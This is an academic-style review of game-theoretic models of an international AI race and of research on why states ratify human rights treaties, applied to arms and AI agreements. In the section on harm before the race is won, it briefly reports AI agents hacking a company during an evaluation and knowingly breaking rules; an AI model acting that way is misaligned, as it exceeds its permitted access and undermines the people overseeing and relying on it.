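|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
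| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.81 | 5.91 |

A pause is therefore easier to sustain when winning matters less or is harder to predict. In practice, σ measures how little a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chances of winning. Roussel and colleagues interpret its effect to mean that states are more willing to pause if they doubt that superintelligence is possible, but their formulas do not quite support this, because in them one of the two states always wins.

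A gap between the rivals creates the Subversion world, in which the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races. Suppose the winner takes all, σ is 0.1 and Δ is 0.2, so that the Frontrunner wins 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. Both race if C is below 1.35, and both pause if it is above 3.56. The Subversion world occurs between those two values.

The model also implies that the further behind a Laggard is, the more it must fear catastrophe before it will pause. This follows from the assumption that only the winner's system is dangerous, so a Laggard with little chance of winning also has little chance of causing a disaster. By contrast, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another strategic model of risky technology, a laggard that is not very capable leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader.

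### Prisoner's dilemma or trust problem

Scholars disagree about which game an AI race most resembles. Roussel and colleagues credit Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, with the view that it is a trust dilemma. On this view, racing makes both a great-power war and a loss of control more likely, so restraint is the only sound strategy for a rational state. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in a study for the RAND Corporation, begin with a prisoner's dilemma. As Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, summarises their result, it becomes a coordination game once the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. (A misaligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend.)

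Either side can be right, depending on C and on who creates the danger. Trust decides the outcome only when C is between 1.77 and 2.17 in the worked example, but it does so between 1.59 and 8.86 in the first setting of Roussel and colleagues. In that setting, a state that pauses while an equal rival races reduces the total risk only from 15 percent to about 12 percent, because the rival will probably win and is just as dangerous alone. In the worked example, pausing alone reduces the risk from about 28 percent to 15 percent, so a state can justify it at a lower C.

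The assumption in the worked example is more realistic if systems can do serious harm before anyone has won the race. There is some evidence that they can do at least limited harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites reports of OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation as a sign that current systems knowingly break rules. But that incident was far from a catastrophe, and the largest dangers may come only with the most capable system.

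The answer affects what a treaty has to do. In a stag hunt, it mainly has to reassure each side that the other will pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, it must also make cheating unprofitable. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, a report on verification devices built into AI chips, work out when it would do so. Their model gives each of two states a value of 1 for keeping an existing agreement. If one cheats, a race follows, and the cheat wins with probability w. Winning is worth U, the race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. Neither state gains by cheating when

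U × (1 − p) × w < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the value of winning, U, might be at most 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe, p, at least 0.1. With those values, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheat expects at least a 74 percent chance of winning. Monitoring that catches violations quickly keeps that chance, w, close to one half, because the other side can start racing almost at once. But if winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold falls to about 56 percent.

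The same condition shows why a leading state might refuse to join. If it already has an 80 percent chance of winning and values victory at 1.5, it gains from an equal agreement only when p is above about 17 percent. Aarne and Petrie write that the laggard could offer concessions to make joining more attractive. They also admit that states would probably rather lose to other humans than to AI. Their model treats the two as equally bad, so it may understate the temptation to cheat.

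### Cutting corners and knowing the rival

Developers who keep going can also choose how much care to take, which a model with only racing and pausing leaves out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of this choice, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system works safely with probability s. To each team, its own safe win is worth 1, another team's safe win is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

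Each team gives up some safety to improve its chance of winning until the extra risk cancels the benefit. The result depends on what the teams know. If μ is 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
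| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and greater enmity make disaster more likely in these cases. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that information can also raise the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes risks if another is close behind. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, have neither of these reasons to take risks.

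In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) apply similar reasoning to states developing a dangerous military technology. They find that revealing capabilities can either reduce or increase the risk. It reduces the risk when states discover they are far apart and so compete less. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. Roussel and colleagues' model implies the same, since a low σ makes racing more attractive.

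These results complicate the case for monitoring. Inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping to a limit may also reveal how close that rival is to winning the race. That knowledge could be harmless or even calming while the limit holds, but dangerous if the limit fails.

Armstrong and colleagues limit how bad a disaster can be. For any team, the gap between a disaster and a rival's safe win is never larger than the value of its own safe win, and at an enmity of 1 the two outcomes are equally bad. Their teams therefore have less reason for caution than a government that thinks extinction would be many times worse than defeat.

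### The suicide region

It seems natural that states would stop racing if the catastrophe were terrible enough. Tan argues that they might not. In this model, the first state to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the prize, V, goes to the leader except for a share S that goes to the follower. Otherwise, both suffer a loss of D. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

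Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The follower bears the same risk as the leader, so (1 − π)D cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. But leading has a positive expected value only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because states there deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off.

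Suppose π is 0.85, the prize V is 1, I is 0.1, D is 10 and the follower gets nothing. The leader expects −0.75 and the follower expects −1.5, so each state tries to deploy first. They would do so for any prize above 0.12, though deployment is worthwhile only for a prize above 1.88. If D were 2, it would be worthwhile for a prize above 0.47. Greater danger therefore widens the suicide region between the two thresholds without making either state more cautious. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, shows that if the winner takes everything, the region exists whenever there is any risk of catastrophe.

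Roussel and colleagues therefore expect a frightening accident to make a pause more likely by increasing fear. Tan expects such a "warning shot" to change little unless governments respond by changing the payoffs, for example through liability rules.

The two models disagree because Tan compares leading only with following. In the numerical example, each state would get 0 if nobody deployed, which is better than −0.75. A state that expected its rival to wait would therefore have good reason to wait too. Tan defends the comparison by assuming that the race has already begun and that the rival will keep accelerating. That may describe the final stage of a race, but it rules out a pause by assumption. Tan's own treatment of nuclear deterrence shows that the result depends on this assumption. There, a state that holds back can expect to survive, and a larger D does discourage a first strike.

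Fear can even encourage racing if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. A state that rates its own system 90 percent safe and its rival's 80 percent safe gains an extra 0.1D by deploying first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds similar reasoning in public statements by the heads of AI companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related argument in 2024, that the United States should build a lead and then use part of it for safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that the United States might not use its lead for safety.

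Tan's main remedies are to penalise an unsafe leader and to guarantee the follower a share of the prize. With a D of 10 in the example, the follower would need about 48 percent of the prize. A treaty could promise such a share, but a state that had gained overwhelming power might not honour it. Penalising the leader is no easier because, as Kapelko points out, no world authority exists to impose penalties. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary broker that would help AI developers share resources and spend its fees on safety research. This works only if the research does not also speed up the race.

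Monitoring has mixed effects in Tan's account. A state that sees its rival is years from success has time to work on safety, but if it sees that its rival is about to succeed, it may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Testing the shared assumptions

Most of these models have two players, each treated as a single decision-maker. This is a reasonable start because computing power and talent are so concentrated in the United States and China. But Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to make a moratorium harder to sustain, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

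Governments are also divided internally. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, a newsletter essay, says that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders within one government may judge the same uncertainty differently. Roussel and colleagues add that a president facing an election every four years may favor short-term gains over the country's long-term interest.

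The United States and China may not both be racing. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that Washington has loosened controls on advanced chip exports to China, which is inconsistent with being determined to win. In the Trust world, either country could start a race because it falsely believes the other is already racing.

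The 15 percent risk is another weak point. Roussel and colleagues base it on expert surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction are around 5 percent, but in one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. These figures do not directly give the risk of racing. The share of researchers who see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster is not the probability of that disaster, and the model requires the difference in risk between racing and pausing. The model assumes that pausing removes the danger completely.

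The thresholds for C depend heavily on how much risk each racer adds. In the worked example, lowering that risk from 15 percent to 5 percent raises the thresholds from 1.77 and 2.17 to 7.1 and 7.5.

Nobody knows C either. A government that thinks about human extinction might set C far above any threshold in these models, but its choice depends on how much worse the catastrophe is than defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. In the worked example, if defeat is as bad as the catastrophe, racing is always the best choice, however large C is.

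### The state that doubts the danger

A government that does not believe in the catastrophe has no reason to pause to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of.

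They reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People could not have conceived of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real threat. They also argue that the possible loss is so great that even a government that considers the fears probably unfounded should take them seriously. In the worked example, a government that puts the risk from each racer at 1 percent should still pause if C is above about 40. This argument will persuade only leaders willing to act on small probabilities of enormous losses.

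Roussel and colleagues answer that beliefs are changing. Besides opinion polls, they cite warnings by leading researchers in 2023, an American executive order on AI safety that October, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at a summit in Britain in November. Several governments then set up AI safety institutes. These steps show that governments take AI safety more seriously than they did, but signing a declaration or opening an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. Rendall and colleagues cite more recent evidence to the contrary, including President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

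Convincing only one of the two governments of the danger is also not enough. In the worked example, if a fearful state pauses regardless of what its rival does, a doubtful rival can race and win 90 percent of the time instead of half. Better monitoring would reveal the racing but would not give the doubtful state a reason to stop.

A bargain could give a state that doubts the danger a reason to accept limits. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of competition over risky technologies, shows that rivals can sometimes keep a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard then has something to gain even if it thinks the danger is imaginary. A leader that doubts the danger is harder to satisfy, because the laggard would have to offer something worth more than the leader's chance of winning.

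## Theories of why states bind themselves when others give nothing in return

In the game models, a state limits itself to get something from a rival. Human rights treaties offer no such exchange, so scholars have looked mainly to domestic politics to explain why governments join them.

### Binding future governments

The European Convention on Human Rights, in force since 1953, is unusually demanding because it lets people bring their own government before an international court whose rulings the government must obey. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), Moravcsik asks why any government would want such a court.

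Moravcsik argues that new democracies bind themselves in order to lock in democratic rule. Their politicians may lose power to people who would abolish elections, and an outside court makes elections harder to abolish. The court may also strike down laws that the present government likes, which he calls a "sovereignty cost". On this theory, a government should accept that risk only if it is seriously worried about what its successors might do.

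Most of the negotiators expected a ruling to rouse voters, judges and legislators at home, not to bring foreign governments to the rescue of a failing democracy. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the convention's chief French advocate, asked whether Fascism would have triumphed in Italy if the murder of the socialist politician Giacomo Matteotti had led to an international trial. He was also thinking of the French Communist Party, which then won more votes than any other party in France.

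If Moravcsik is right, new democracies should want a strong court and dictatorships should oppose one. Old democracies should oppose it too, since they would be bound by the court without needing its protection. This last prediction sets lock-in apart from two rival theories, one in which great powers impose human rights on weaker states and another in which the most committed democracies spread them by persuasion. Both rival theories predict that Britain would have led the campaign for the court.

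Moravcsik compares governments' positions on two proposals. One would have required every member to accept the court's jurisdiction, and the other would have required them all to let individuals bring complaints.

| Type of state in 1950 | Wanted both to be compulsory | Opposed making one or both compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic only since some point between 1920 and 1950 | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | None |
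| Democratic since before 1920 | Belgium | Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden |
| Unstable or not fully democratic | None | Greece, Turkey |

Other explanations fit the pattern less well. Among the colonial powers, France and Belgium supported a strong court while Britain and the Netherlands opposed it. Countries that Germany had invaded were also divided.

British government papers show why an old democracy resisted the convention. The Foreign Office told the Cabinet that British law already met its standards in all but a few trivial cases. But Lord Chancellor Jowitt worried that judges could no longer jail people who threw eggs at them, and officials warned in another brief of lawsuits from "Communists, crooks, and cranks". These objections were minor, but ministers saw no benefit to Britain that outweighed them. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told his negotiators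 to veto compulsory individual complaints even if no other country sided with them. Britain signed after individual complaints and the court's jurisdiction both became optional.

Moravcsik's confidential British records are good evidence of why Britain opposed a strong court. His evidence of why new democracies wanted one is weaker. He had no such records for France, Italy and West Germany, so he relies largely on speeches in the Council of Europe's assembly, although he warns elsewhere in the article that public statements are a poor guide to motives.

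Greece and Turkey are also awkward cases, since fragile democracies should gain most from lock-in. Moravcsik classes both as not yet democratic and notes that they later fell back into dictatorship. Simmons notes that negotiators in 1950 may not have foreseen this. She adds that an unstable non-democracy is hard to distinguish from a country desperately trying to protect its first democratic gains. Moving one of them to another row would leave most of the pattern intact.

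It would count against the lock-in theory if new democracies were no more willing than old ones to bind themselves, or if states accepted stronger commitments as their democracies became more secure. The second happened in Western Europe, where every government accepted both optional provisions over the next five decades as democracy became more secure. Moravcsik concedes that lock-in cannot be the main reason they did so.

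A related theory treats a demanding commitment as a signal to others. Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse argue that a democratising government convinces people at home and abroad that it is serious about reform by joining a demanding human rights institution. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* derives two predictions from theories of this kind. Such institutions should attract newly democratic governments, and they should also attract governments whose democratic institutions are weak. A country that has been a fragile democracy for decades would fit only the second description.

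### Courts, reporters and campaigners

Moravcsik assumes that the loss of sovereignty is the same for every state or varies at random, while Hathaway argues that it varies predictably. In her account, a government considers both how much it would have to change and how likely anyone is to make it change. Other states rarely enforce human rights treaties, so that likelihood depends mostly on domestic courts, reporters and campaign groups.

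Suppose a democracy would need to make changes with a burden of 10 to comply, and its courts and voters are 90 percent likely to insist on them. Its expected burden is 9. A dictatorship might need changes with a burden of 100, but if the chance of having to make them is only 5 percent, its expected burden is 5. With these illustrative numbers, the country with the far worse record has less to lose by joining.

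Hathaway still expects democracies to join more often than dictatorships overall, because they tend to have better records and to share the treaties' principles. But she expects democracies with poor records to hold back. Among dictatorships, she expects a poor record to matter little. It might even make joining more likely, since the government can appear to improve without doing so. The theory would be wrong if abusive dictatorships avoided these treaties as much as abusive democracies do, or if such dictatorships readily joined treaties with strong outside enforcement, since they could then expect to have to comply.

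Campaign groups complicate these predictions. Hathaway notes that they press a government to ratify a treaty, but the government also knows they will hold it to the treaty afterwards. A country with many such groups could therefore be quicker or slower to join than a country with few.

In her 2007 paper, Hathaway adds the idea of collateral consequences. Donors, investors, trading partners or voters may treat a government better because it has joined a treaty, although the treaty does not require them to. Governments that depend most on this goodwill should join soonest. Simmons doubts that ratification alone earns much beyond good publicity, but she thinks some governments may believe it will impress investors. This possibility makes the theory harder to disprove, because a government might have joined expecting more aid and investment even if neither rose afterward.

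### Supporters who stay out and doubters who join

Simmons uses the term "false negatives" for states that support a treaty's aims but do not ratify it. These states face three main obstacles at home, one of which is the legislature. Some leaders can ratify a treaty on their own, while others need a majority in two chambers or a supermajority.

Federal systems add another obstacle because treaties can override local laws. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Tasmania's ban on sex between men violated the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Two years later, Australia gave its state governments more say before it ratifies a treaty.

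The third is the common law system used in Britain and many of its former colonies, where judges develop the law through precedent. Judges there tend to be more independent, so a government cannot easily escape their rulings or predict how they will interpret a treaty. In 1992 Australia's attorney general, Michael Duffy, complained that courts had interpreted some treaty terms more broadly than the government thought appropriate.

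Simmons therefore expects slower ratification in federal and common law countries than in other countries that respect rights as much. If these institutions made no difference, her explanation of false negatives would fail.

Simmons's strategic ratifiers are governments that ratify treaties they may not honour. Burundi, Uzbekistan and Cambodia have ratified all six of the main UN human rights treaties, yet few people would say they have good human rights records. Simmons thinks such governments are gambling that they can avoid the consequences, especially if they do not expect to be in office when those consequences arrive. She expects more of these ratifications where outsiders know little about a government's behaviour, and fewer as monitoring improves.

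Some governments misjudge the risk of ratifying a treaty. Augusto Pinochet's military government in Chile ratified the Convention against Torture in 1988, and a decade later lawyers used it against him in Britain. His former human rights adviser said it had never occurred to the government that this could happen.

Simmons's categories can explain almost any decision after the fact, since an abusive government that joins can be labelled "strategic" and a decent one that refuses a "false negative". Her more specific predictions about legislatures, courts and information make the theory testable.

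### Why a torturing dictator might sign

Hollyer and Rosendorff (2010) note that some of the harshest autocracies join human rights treaties and others do not, so dictatorship alone cannot explain which states join. Two theories might explain the difference.

The political scientist James Vreeland argues on his blog Vreelander (2010) that some dictatorships sign the Convention against Torture as a concession to opposition parties. In a dictatorship with one party or none, few people dare to challenge the regime, so it tortures fewer people. Where the dictator allows several parties, more people speak out and some go further than the regime will tolerate, so torture increases. But the parties also have enough influence to demand concessions, and signing the convention is a small one. Torture and signing therefore go together because allowing several parties makes both more likely. Vreeland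 would be wrong if dictatorships without opposition parties signed just as often.

Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, argue that a dictator signs to frighten the opposition. If signing makes torture riskier for the ruler, perhaps because a court might punish it one day, only a ruler determined to stay in power will sign and keep torturing. In a draft quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Dictators, Torture Conventions, and Signaling* (2010), they claimed that such states ratify "explicitly because they do not intend to comply".

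Suppose, for example, that a determined ruler values staying in power at 10 and a half-hearted one values it at 4. Signing and then torturing adds an expected loss of 3. If opponents believe a ruler is determined, some give up, and the ruler's chance of survival rises by 50 percentage points. That increase is worth 5 to the determined ruler, who signs because it exceeds the loss, but only 2 to the half-hearted one, who does not sign. Opponents can therefore infer from a signature that the ruler is determined.

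The signal works only if the added harm is between 2 and 5. If it is below 2, both rulers would sign and opponents would learn nothing, and if it is above 5, neither ruler would sign. Hollyer and Rosendorff's theory therefore requires a treaty that might do a ruler real harm, whereas in Hathaway's theory dictators join because they expect almost no harm.

If Hollyer and Rosendorff are right, dictators who torture heavily should be more likely to sign, and those who sign should face less opposition and stay in power longer. If opponents grew bolder after a dictator signed, the theory would be wrong.

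Pinochet's case does not fit this theory well. If his government never imagined that anyone would use the convention against him, ratifying it could not have shown that he was willing to take that risk. Dictators who signed after his arrest in 1998 had a clearer warning that it could be used against them.

### Fitting in and making empty promises

Governments may also join a treaty because comparable states have done so. The legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks call this acculturation and distinguish it from persuasion, in which a government comes to believe that the treaty is right. An acculturated government conforms because membership has become part of being a respectable state, whatever its officials think of the treaty's contents.

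Sociologists had already described a similar process in organisations. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui explain that organisations often copy standard models because others regard them as legitimate, even when the models do not help them do their work. Governments learn what others expect of them on treaties through conferences, international organisations and the ratifications of similar states. If acculturation explains why states join, those with the most international ties should join first, and the theory would lose much of its support if isolated states joined just as quickly.

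Simmons objects that a global model does not explain why some governments embrace it and others resist. She also finds that governments imitate their neighbours' ratifications most in regions where human rights practices have converged little and information is poor. This imitation looks more like a calculated attempt to avoid criticism than a shared sense of what is proper.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui combine this sociological approach with their view that governments often ratify weakly monitored treaties as window dressing. Ratifying makes a government look more legitimate, which makes it harder for outsiders to press for further change, and the government can use the treaty to deflect criticism while repression gets worse. But activists can later use the same promise to embarrass the government, even if it required nothing of the government at first. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this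 the "paradox of empty promises".

Guatemala had ratified all six main UN human rights treaties by 1992, and abuses there reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. This does not show that ratification made abuses worse, because the country was also in a civil war. The two halves of the theory are also in tension, because if activists regularly turned empty promises into real pressure, governments should learn to stop making them. The claim that ratification shields governments from outside criticism would fail if that criticism did not ease afterward, and the hope placed in activists would fail if ratification gave them no extra influence.

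These theories also need to specify which legal act they explain. *Committed to Rights* shows that where the legislature must approve treaties, governments sign to declare their support early, and human rights practices begin to change at signature rather than at ratification. A researcher who looks only at ratification dates could place such a government's decision years too late.

### Which mechanisms could work for weapons and AI

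Moravcsik gives three conditions for lock-in outside human rights. The government must fear that its policies will not survive a change of power, other governments must broadly support those policies, and the agreement must help persuade people at home to keep them. Mexico, one of his examples, won few concessions from the United States and Canada in the North American Free Trade Agreement but used it to protect market reforms from later governments. None of his examples involves limits on weapons, and Hathaway mentions arms control only as a contrast to human rights, so applying their theories to arms and AI goes beyond what either has argued.

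A civilian government that had just replaced a military one could meet all three conditions. It might join a ban on nuclear weapons to stop future generals from restarting a bomb programme. But lock-in works only if somebody notices the breach. Torture victims know what happened and may be able to go to court, whereas a secret weapons laboratory has no obvious victim and its staff may face prison for talking about it. International inspectors could report a breach, but they might also learn other military secrets. The withdrawal clause common in arms treaties also lets a later government that opposes the ban leave lawfully within months.

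Domestic enforcement is also weaker when the work is secret, since voters and judges cannot punish a breach they do not know about. The problem is probably smaller in democracies, where reporters and legislators are more likely to expose a breach. That difference matters more for weapons than for torture, because a democracy may be in danger if it keeps to a missile limit while its rival secretly cheats. A democracy with a strong press and independent courts could therefore be easier to trust but more reluctant to sign.

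Citizens may find it easier to police frontier AI than secret weapons work, because private companies build many of the systems. Employees can talk to reporters, customers can see some of what the systems do, and courts can demand company records. Armed forces that build their own systems can hide much more. Some AI rules, such as those in the Council of Europe's AI convention, also resemble human rights law, so individuals may notice when a government breaks them.

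The obstacles Simmons identifies to ratifying human rights treaties apply with little change to treaties on arms and AI. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate for a missile treaty, just as for a human rights treaty. Federalism should be a smaller obstacle to limits on missiles, which national governments control, than to limits on AI companies, which states or provinces may also regulate.

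Hollyer and Rosendorff's signal is much harder to apply to arms control. A dictator who openly breaks a torture ban frightens opponents at home, but one who openly breaks an arms limit mainly alarms foreign rivals, who can arm in response. Vreeland's mechanism requires only an organised group that wants restraint and a government seeking a concession that demands little of it. For example, a government might respond to public fear of AI by signing a declaration instead of regulating its companies.

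Acculturation does not depend on courts or leaked secrets, because governments can see who has joined. It should work best on states that have little to give up. A country without a leading AI company can accept limits on frontier AI simply to stay in line with its neighbours. The United States and China have few comparable states to imitate except each other, so acculturation is unlikely to explain why either would hold back.

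Empty promises should also be common in AI agreements without monitoring. A government could point to its signature whenever campaigners asked for stricter rules, much as Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui describe. The signature would not satisfy a military rival, which would want proof.

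## Statistical studies of who ratifies human rights treaties

Theories of human rights commitment make different predictions about which governments join treaties first and what happens to them afterwards. Since the early 2000s, political scientists, lawyers and sociologists have tested these predictions on the ratification records of more than 100 countries at a time. They have found little evidence for the popular idea that other states reward governments for joining.

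### How a ratification study works

The basic unit of these studies is the country-year, which is one country in one calendar year. For each country-year, the researcher records whether the country ratified the treaty, how democratic it was, how much abuse monitors reported, and so on.

Most researchers estimate the "hazard", or the chance that a state joins a treaty in a given year if it has not joined already, because a list of current members doesn't show how long each state waited. A state enters the data when the treaty opens or when it becomes independent, and it leaves once it ratifies. In Hathaway's main analysis of the Convention against Torture, 152 countries spent a combined 1,441 years outside the treaty and 105 of them ratified, so the average chance was about 7 percent a year.

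The results show how much a characteristic multiplies a state's chance of joining in a given year. If new governments are twice as likely as old ones to join, a yearly chance of 7 percent becomes 14 percent, and the chance of joining within ten years rises from 52 to 78 percent.

Researchers add control variables to compare countries that are otherwise alike. Rich countries are more often democracies, for example, so a study that ignored income might attribute an effect of wealth to democracy. A result is "statistically significant" if chance alone would rarely produce a pattern so strong, usually less than one time in 20. A significant association may still be small, and it may not be causal.

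### Abusive democracies and abusive dictatorships

Hathaway uses this method to test her theory that governments avoid treaties their own courts and voters would enforce. Her data cover the torture convention from 1984 to 2003, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights from 1972 to 2003, and the UN convention on discrimination against women from 1979 to 2002. She also studies the optional clauses that allow complaints under the first two. She scores democracy from 0 to 10 and torture from 0 (none reported) to 2 (extensive). Her data include 1,051 country-years of reported torture in states that scored at least 6 for democracy, which is enough to make the comparison worthwhile.

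The table shows a state's yearly chance of ratifying the torture convention, calculated from her estimates, as a multiple of the chance for a full dictatorship with no reported torture.

| | No torture | Some torture | Extensive torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dictatorship | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Full democracy | 4.9 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Among full democracies, each step up in torture lowers the chance of ratifying by about 30 percent, as the theory predicts. Among dictatorships, the chance rises with torture, but this result is less certain. Hathaway treats it as insignificant, although in her table it is significant at the 10 percent level.

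By the same looser test, a bad record deters democracies more than dictatorships in eight of her eleven models. The difference is not significant in either model that measures abuse by the unfairness of trials. Some of her measures are also rough. She measures discrimination against women by the gap between male and female literacy, which may reflect a country's schools decades earlier as much as its present government.

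Hathaway also concludes that among countries with equally poor records, democracies are less likely to join than dictatorships. Her torture estimates barely support this. Where torture is extensive, democracies are only about 10 percent less likely to join than dictatorships, and where there is some torture, they are twice as likely. Her models of political terror, a broader measure of repression, support the claim better, at least for the worst offenders. It is safer to conclude that a bad record discourages democracies, but not dictatorships, from joining.

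### The selection effect

This pattern makes it harder to tell whether treaties work. Hathaway reports that democracies in the torture convention torture less than democracies outside it, while dictatorships in the convention torture more than those outside. Differences in who joins could produce these figures even if the convention neither restrains democracies nor emboldens dictators.

Suppose a treaty is open to 100 democracies and 100 dictatorships and changes no state's behaviour. In each group, half of the states that torture join. Most democracies that do not torture also join, but most dictatorships that do not torture stay out.

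| | Torturers: join / stay out | Others: join / stay out | Members that torture | Non-members that torture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 10 / 10 | 60 / 20 | 14% | 33% |
| Dictatorships | 30 / 30 | 10 / 30 | 75% | 50% |

Membership seems to cut torture by more than half among democracies and to increase it by half among dictatorships, though it did neither.

One remedy is matching, in which the researcher pairs each state that joined with a similar state that did not. Comparing torturers only with torturers of the same regime type removes the false effect in the example. But matching accounts only for measured differences. A government that has already decided to end torture may ratify the convention and then end torture, while its match has the same measured traits but no such plan.

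Another remedy is to find an "instrument", something that makes a state more or less likely to join but does not otherwise affect its conduct. Hathaway was collecting data on states' ratification practices for this purpose. A rule that two-thirds of the legislature must approve a treaty might qualify, but not if countries with strong legislatures treat prisoners better for other reasons.

### Treaties that let victims complain

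If governments join because a treaty costs them nothing, they should become more selective when it has better monitoring. Cole (2004), in *Sovereignty Relinquished*, tests this on more than 130 countries between 1966 and 1999 by comparing three agreements:

- The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires little more than a report every five years.
- The covenant on civil and political rights lets a UN committee ask for reports at any time. Governments may also agree to let other governments accuse them, but none had used this procedure when Cole wrote.
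- The First Optional Protocol to the civil rights covenant lets individuals complain to the committee. By April 2004 it had received 1,279 complaints, and had decided 349 for the alleged victim and 103 for the state.

A state's human rights record, scored from 1 to 5, made no reliable difference to whether it joined either covenant. But each one-point improvement raised its yearly chance of joining the protocol by about half, so a state with the best score was four to six times as likely to join as one with the worst.

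A 1993 UN human rights conference had a similarly uneven effect. Ratifications of the civil rights covenant rose around that time, after allowing for other influences, but ratifications of the protocol did not. Governments with poor records were apparently willing to write reports and make announcements, but not to let victims file complaints.

This is good evidence that many governments expect weakly monitored treaties to burden them very little. It is weaker evidence about the differences between the two covenants, because 134 of the 154 countries that had ratified either by 2002 ratified both at the same time. Cole also had no human rights scores for the years before 1975, so he used each country's typical score from later years. The score for a government in 1970 may therefore reflect what its successors did in the 1990s.

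Cole's finding that a state's human rights record did not affect whether it joined the covenants may be compatible with Hathaway's results, despite the apparent conflict, because Cole estimated one average effect for all kinds of government. If a bad record deters democracies but not dictatorships, the average effect may be too small to detect. This could also explain why Simmons found no link between past conduct and commitment to any of six UN treaties. Hathaway and Cole both find that abuse makes some governments stay out of the protocol.

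### The search for lock-in

Simmons tests whether Moravcsik's account of Europe in 1950, in which new democracies bound their future governments, also explains later UN treaties. Her main models use 2,510 country-years. She scores commitment to the civil rights covenant from 0 to 6, with 1 point for signing, 2 for ratifying and an extra point for each optional step, such as ratifying the protocol that abolishes the death penalty. By 2000, Ecuador and eight Western European states had taken every step.

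Simmons found that long-established democracies committed most to the civil rights covenant. If lock-in were the main motive, the newest and least stable democracies should have done so instead. Compared with non-democracies, commitment was 1.39 higher on her model's scale for countries that had been democratic since the First World War, 0.59 higher for those democratic since the Second, and 0.38 higher for those whose democracy had been interrupted. Neither fluctuation in a country's democracy score nor its improvement over five years had a reliable effect.

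Of the other five treaties, only the torture convention fits the theory. Interrupted democracies scored 0.66 on it and the oldest democracies 0.55, a difference too small to be strong evidence.

This may be an unfair test of lock-in, because Moravcsik was explaining support for a court that could rule against governments. A new democracy has little reason to use a treaty to bind its successors if they can easily ignore it. Cole's results for the Optional Protocol are a better test, because the protocol at least lets victims complain. In the first three years after a communist government fell, a country was three to five times as likely as others to ratify the covenants in a given year, but no more likely to ratify the protocol. Cole suggests that the new governments feared complaints about abuses that had not yet stopped.

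Hathaway, by contrast, finds that regimes less than ten years old were 2.6 to 4 times as likely as older ones to ratify the protocol, and at least twice as likely to ratify each of the three main treaties. But she does not report separate results for new democracies and new dictatorships, so her findings support signalling at least as well as lock-in.

Lock-in might work better with stronger institutions. Schoner's *Empowering the Individual* (2020) lists Simmons and Danner's (2010) study of the International Criminal Court among the work that attributes commitment to a wish to lock in liberal policies. That court can try individuals, so a future leader has more to fear from it than from a critical report.

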